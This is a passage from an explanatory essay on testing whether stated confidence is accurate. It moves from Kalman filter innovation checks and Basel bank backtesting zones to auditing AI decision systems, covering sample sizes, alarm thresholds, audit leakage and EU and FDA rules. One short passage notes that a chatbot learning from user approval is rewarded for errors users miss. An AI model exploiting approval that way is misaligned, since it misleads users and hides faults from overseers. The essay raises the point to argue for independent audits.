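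The test can miss a fault if the window is too early or too short. For the drifting boat, the first 20 innovations give a sum of about 28 on average, which usually passes, although the estimate is by then 10 meters behind with a reported standard deviation of 2.2 meters. The 20 innovations after the hundredth reading give about 630. A small but steady fault needs a longer window. Innovations 25 percent larger than expected give a sum of about 31 over 20 readings and pass more than half the time, but over 200 readings they give about 312, above the limit of 234.

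Engineers can run this test without knowing the boat's true position. A stricter test compares the estimate with the truth, but *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that it can be run only in simulation or with an external validation system. The innovation test, however, can miss a constant error in the receiver. If the receiver always reads five meters too far north, the estimate will be off by the same amount, so the two will agree and the innovations will look normal. Roxanne's gauge had the same problem when it always read a quarter of a tank too high.

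Engineers can also spoil the test by discarding readings. Many tracking systems use *gating*, which means ignoring any reading too far from the prediction because it may belong to another object. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual chi-square limits don't apply to the readings that remain. Suppose a filter drops every innovation more than two expected standard deviations from zero, and its innovations are really three times as large as expected. The sum for 20 accepted readings then averages about 25 instead of 180, so the filter usually passes. The fault shows up in the rejection rate, which is about 50 percent when it should be under 5 percent.

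The same ratio works for a decision system if the squared prediction error replaces the squared innovation and p(1 − p) replaces S. The average ratio is 1 for the first section's calibrated system A and 5.7 for the overconfident system B. But a single wrong answer at 95 percent confidence adds 19 to the sum, so the chi-square limits are unreliable for small samples of right-or-wrong outcomes. Counting the errors, as bank supervisors do, is simpler.

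### Backtesting a bank's risk model

A large bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. Each day the model produces a *value-at-risk*, a loss the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. *Backtesting* compares these estimates with the losses that followed. If the model is right, losses should exceed the value-at-risk about 2.5 times in 250 trading days.

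The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards that countries then adopt, sorts the results into three zones. The boundaries and multipliers below come from the Committee's *Internal models approach*, and the probabilities come from its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last four columns give the chance of landing in each zone if losses really exceed the limit on 1, 2, 3 or 5 percent of days.

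| Zone | Times broken | Capital multiplier | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

There are three zones because the Basel Committee concluded that no single cut-off would make it rare both to reject an accurate model and to pass an inaccurate one. With a cut-off at five, supervisors would reject about one accurate model in nine and still pass 44 percent of models whose limit fails twice as often as it should. With a cut-off at ten, they would almost never reject an accurate model but would pass nearly all of the models that fail twice as often. In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the capital requirement and should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model. In the red zone, the supervisor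 raises the requirement further or forbids the bank to use the model.

The multipliers also act as a rough recalibration. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model's limit is really a 98 percent limit. If losses follow a bell curve, a true 99 percent limit is about 13 percent higher, which matches the increase from a multiplier of 1.50 to one of 1.70. The Committee acknowledges that real losses have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the limit may need a larger correction.

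Other rules make it harder for a bank to pass by choosing favorable data. If the bank can't produce the day's loss or the day's limit, that day counts as a breach. The bank must also count breaches twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day, and use the larger count. Actual results alone could make a sound model look bad, because trading during the day changes the positions the limit was calculated for.

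Counting breaches still ignores their size, so a loss one dollar over the limit counts the same as one a billion dollars over. A bank with an absurdly high limit never leaves the green zone, although holding too much capital is expensive. A limit that stayed the same all year could be broken two or three times, as intended, but with every breach in the same turbulent week. Like system C, such a limit would be calibrated but useless for telling dangerous days from quiet ones.

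### Auditing an AI decision system

An operator can run a similar test on an AI system:

1. Record the confidence of every decision, along with the input and the version of the model, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Choose cases at random from all decisions, including those that nobody doubted.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the system's answer establish the outcome.
4. Compare confidence with outcomes, both overall and in subgroups.
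5. Set alarms at error counts that would be unlikely if the confidence were accurate.
6. Decide in advance which results will lead to recalibration, restriction or withdrawal.

Recording confidence first prevents anyone from revising it in hindsight. The version matters because a sample that mixes two versions may describe neither.

Auditing a random sample avoids the problem that gating causes. It also works better than checking complaints, which would overstate the error rate and still miss errors that no user noticed.

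An operator can check some kinds of case more often than others, as long as the overall error estimate corrects for it. Suppose a system makes 9,000 decisions at high confidence and 1,000 at low confidence, and reviewers check a random 200 of each. They find 10 errors among the high-confidence cases and 60 among the low-confidence ones. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 17.5 percent, which is too high because low-confidence cases are half the sample but only a tenth of all decisions. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all decisions gives the right estimate, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 percent.

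Random sampling doesn't correct for outcomes that never arrive. If reviewers sample 400 cases, get outcomes for 380 and find 369 correct, accuracy on the cases with outcomes is 97.1 percent. Accuracy over the whole sample could be anywhere from 92.3 percent, if the 20 missing cases were all wrong, to 97.3 percent, if they were all right. The Basel rule on missing data amounts to assuming the worst. That may be too harsh when outcomes go missing by accident, but it gives the people who keep the records a reason to find them.

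The reviewers' own mistakes matter most when the system is very accurate. Suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time, and reviewers wrongly reject 2 percent of its correct answers. The measured error rate is then about 3 percent, three times the real rate. A second reviewer should therefore recheck the rejected answers. But rechecking only those makes the system look better than it is, because any errors the first reviewer missed stay hidden. The second reviewer should also check a random sample of the answers that passed.

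### How many cases to check

Suppose a system's average confidence is 97 percent. In an audit of 400 random cases, about 388 answers should be right and 12 wrong, with a standard deviation of at most 3.4. If only 360 are right, the 40 errors are eight standard deviations above the expected 12. If the confidence were accurate, the chance of this many errors would be less than one in a billion, so the confidence is almost certainly too high. The system's true accuracy is probably between 87 and 93 percent.

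If reviewers check 20 cases and find 18 right, the share is still 90 percent, but that result fits any accuracy from about 68 to 99 percent. A system that is right 97 percent of the time makes two or more errors in 20 cases about 12 percent of the time.

The number of cases needed depends mostly on how small a gap the operator wants to catch. For a system with 97 percent confidence, the sample sizes below give a 90 percent chance of catching the fault and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

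| True accuracy | Gap | Cases needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 points | 100 |
| 94% | 3 points | 400 |
| 96% | 1 point | 3,000 |

Rare errors are even harder to measure. If reviewers check 3,000 random cases and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 0.1 percent, because a system with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing every check. At one million decisions a year, that rate would mean 1,000 errors. When checks find no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so an operator would need about 30,000 checks without an error to support a stated confidence of 99.99 percent.

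The same reasoning applies to any count of zero. In *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026) appraised 80 studies of AI models for dealing with drug-resistant infections. None of the 18 deep-learning studies reported calibration, but they note that with so few studies, the true share could be as high as 17.6 percent. All 80 studies reported discrimination, but 23 percent assessed calibration and 16 percent justified their sample size. These figures are probably higher than those for the field as a whole, because the selection favored better-validated work.

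Checking subgroups separately requires more cases. If one clinic supplies 5 percent of a system's decisions, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 from that clinic, too few to detect even a serious fault. The operator has to sample that clinic more heavily or combine several months of audits. This is probably one reason subgroup checks are rare. Only five of the 80 studies that Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues appraised compared performance across patient characteristics.

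Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 separate subgroups and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64 percent even if the system is perfectly calibrated. The operator can lower the chance for each subgroup to 0.25 percent, which keeps the total at about 5 percent but requires more cases per subgroup. Another option, which requires fewer cases, is to treat an alarm in one subgroup as a reason to draw a new sample from that subgroup.

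### Setting alarms and deciding what follows

The Basel method for setting zone boundaries works with any number of cases and any stated probability. The amber zone starts at the first count for which an accurate system has at least a 95 percent chance of producing that many errors or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99 percent. For a system with a stated confidence of 97 percent and 100 random checks a week, amber starts at six errors and red at 11.

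| True accuracy | Green (0–5 errors) | Amber (6–10) | Red (11 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 94% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| 90% | 6% | 53% | 42% |

An accurate system will have about four amber weeks a year by chance, so an amber week should lead to a response that takes little work, such as doubling the next week's sample. Red weeks are so unlikely for an accurate system that a single one is enough to justify a lot of work.

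One week's sample often fails to reveal that a system is right only 94 percent of the time. Four weeks of samples make 400 cases. The amber zone for 400 cases starts at 18 errors, and such a system will reach it about nine times in ten. An operator can use both windows, the weekly one to catch sudden failures and the four-week one to catch gradual drift, though this will produce a few more false alarms.

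What to do after an alarm depends on the fault:

- If confidence is too high by a similar amount everywhere, the operator can recalibrate it.
- If the fault is confined to one kind of case, the operator can send those cases to people and keep the system for the rest.
- If errors now cost more than correct decisions gain, the operator should withdraw the system.

Operators can set the cut-off for withdrawing a system by comparing what an error loses with what a correct decision gains. In the first section's example, an error loses nine times what a correct decision gains. If a correct decision gains 1, a system that is right 97 percent of the time gains 0.7 per decision on average, and one that is right 90 percent of the time gains nothing. In that example, an audit with 360 correct answers in 400 would be a good reason to stop using the system. Recalibration would correct its confidence,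 but acting on its answers would still gain nothing on average.

Operators should settle these rules before the audit because they can always find an explanation for a bad result afterward. Dawid's coherent forecaster could blame any number of misses on luck. Banks must record an explanation for every breach, and under narrow conditions they may leave a breach out of the count if the supervisor doesn't object. For individual trading desks, the Basel Committee sets a fixed cap on breaches. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99 percent limit in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5 percent limit, must calculate its capital by a standard formula instead of the bank's model.

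### Feedback inside the system and audits outside it

A Kalman filter uses every innovation to correct its estimate immediately. An AI system can also learn from each outcome as it arrives, for example by adjusting its confidence. This is much faster than an audit, which may take weeks and covers only a few hundred cases. When a fault causes harm within minutes, only feedback inside the system can limit the damage.

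Fast feedback doesn't help if it shares the system's fault, as it does for the filter with a biased receiver. A chatbot that learns from users' approval will be rewarded for errors that users don't notice. An outside audit can find such faults because it checks the system against a different source, such as a surveyed marker on the shore or an expert who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer.

The audit keeps this advantage only if its cases stay out of training. Suppose an operator trains a system on 400 audited cases and then tests it on the same ones. If the system has memorized them, it will get all 400 right, even if it is still right on only 90 percent of new cases.

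A developer can also leak audit cases into a system less obviously, without training on them. Suppose a developer creates 20 versions of a system, tests each on the same 100 audit cases and keeps the best. If every version is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the best version will typically score 95 or 96. Choosing it by that score fits the system to the audit cases. Recalibrating on the audit cases does too, so the operator needs new cases to find out whether the recalibration worked.

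The operator can release held-out cases for training once they have served their purpose, as long as the next audit draws new ones. This avoids wasting outcomes that may each have required an expert's time or a biopsy. The new cases should not be near-copies of the old, such as a second scan of the same patient. Randomly splitting a single data set keeps the test cases out of training, but both halves share the same hospitals, equipment and record-keeping errors. Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of the studies they appraised called such a split "external validation".

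Banks do their own backtesting and have a reason to undercount breaches, because each one can raise their capital requirement. Supervisors limit undercounting by fixing the definitions, the zones and the treatment of missing data in advance. An AI developer that audits its own system has a similar conflict of interest, and usually also chooses the measure and the threshold.

It is probably best to use both kinds of feedback. The system learns quickly from whatever outcomes it gets, while the operator withholds a small random sample from it until someone independent has scored that sample. If the internal signal looks good but the audit results don't, the operator should suspect the internal signal first, then check the audit's grading.

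### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending and some built into products such as medical devices. *Article 15* (AI Act Service Desk) requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce as far as possible the risk that its biased outputs will become its future inputs.

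Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention calibration. A provider could report a Brier score, but a provider that reported only the share of correct answers would not have to show whether the system's confidence was accurate. The article also requires resilience to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that engineers often take robustness to cover distribution shift, such as the change in images when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Testing for distribution shift could reveal miscalibration, but only if the tester looked at confidence as well as accuracy.

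Under the monitoring duty in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyze data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They also need a written monitoring plan. The article doesn't mention calibration either, and it sets no sample size, error limit or alarm. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by September 2, 2027. The template was going to be mandatory until the EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

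The amendments also postponed the requirements. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

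The date for Article 72 is less clear, because the amending law doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. But the law does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor, so the monitoring duty probably has little effect before the same dates. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives those dates for the duty to report serious incidents, which is in the same chapter of the Act.

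Technical standards could still add a calibration requirement. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as under development.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its general approach to AI in medical devices in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft's recommendations are nonbinding, so it doesn't require manufacturers to measure calibration. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its priorities, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to monitor generative AI medical devices after they go on sale.

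The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device, and how it will test them, before the device goes on sale. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A manufacturer could use such a plan to commit in advance to recalibrating a device when an audit finds a gap of a specified size. But the guidance is a set of recommendations, and manufacturers aren't required to have a plan.

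The bank rules come closer to requiring calibration than either of the EU articles, although they never use the word for this purpose. Under these rules, supervisors compare a stated probability of 1 percent with how often the event happens and penalize the difference. They can do this because every bank makes the same kind of forecast every trading day and knows the result by evening. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI systems whose outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers, such as fraud detection. For a system that predicts two-year survival, the rule would also have to specify what counts as an outcome, who establishes it and how to treat patients whose results are missing.
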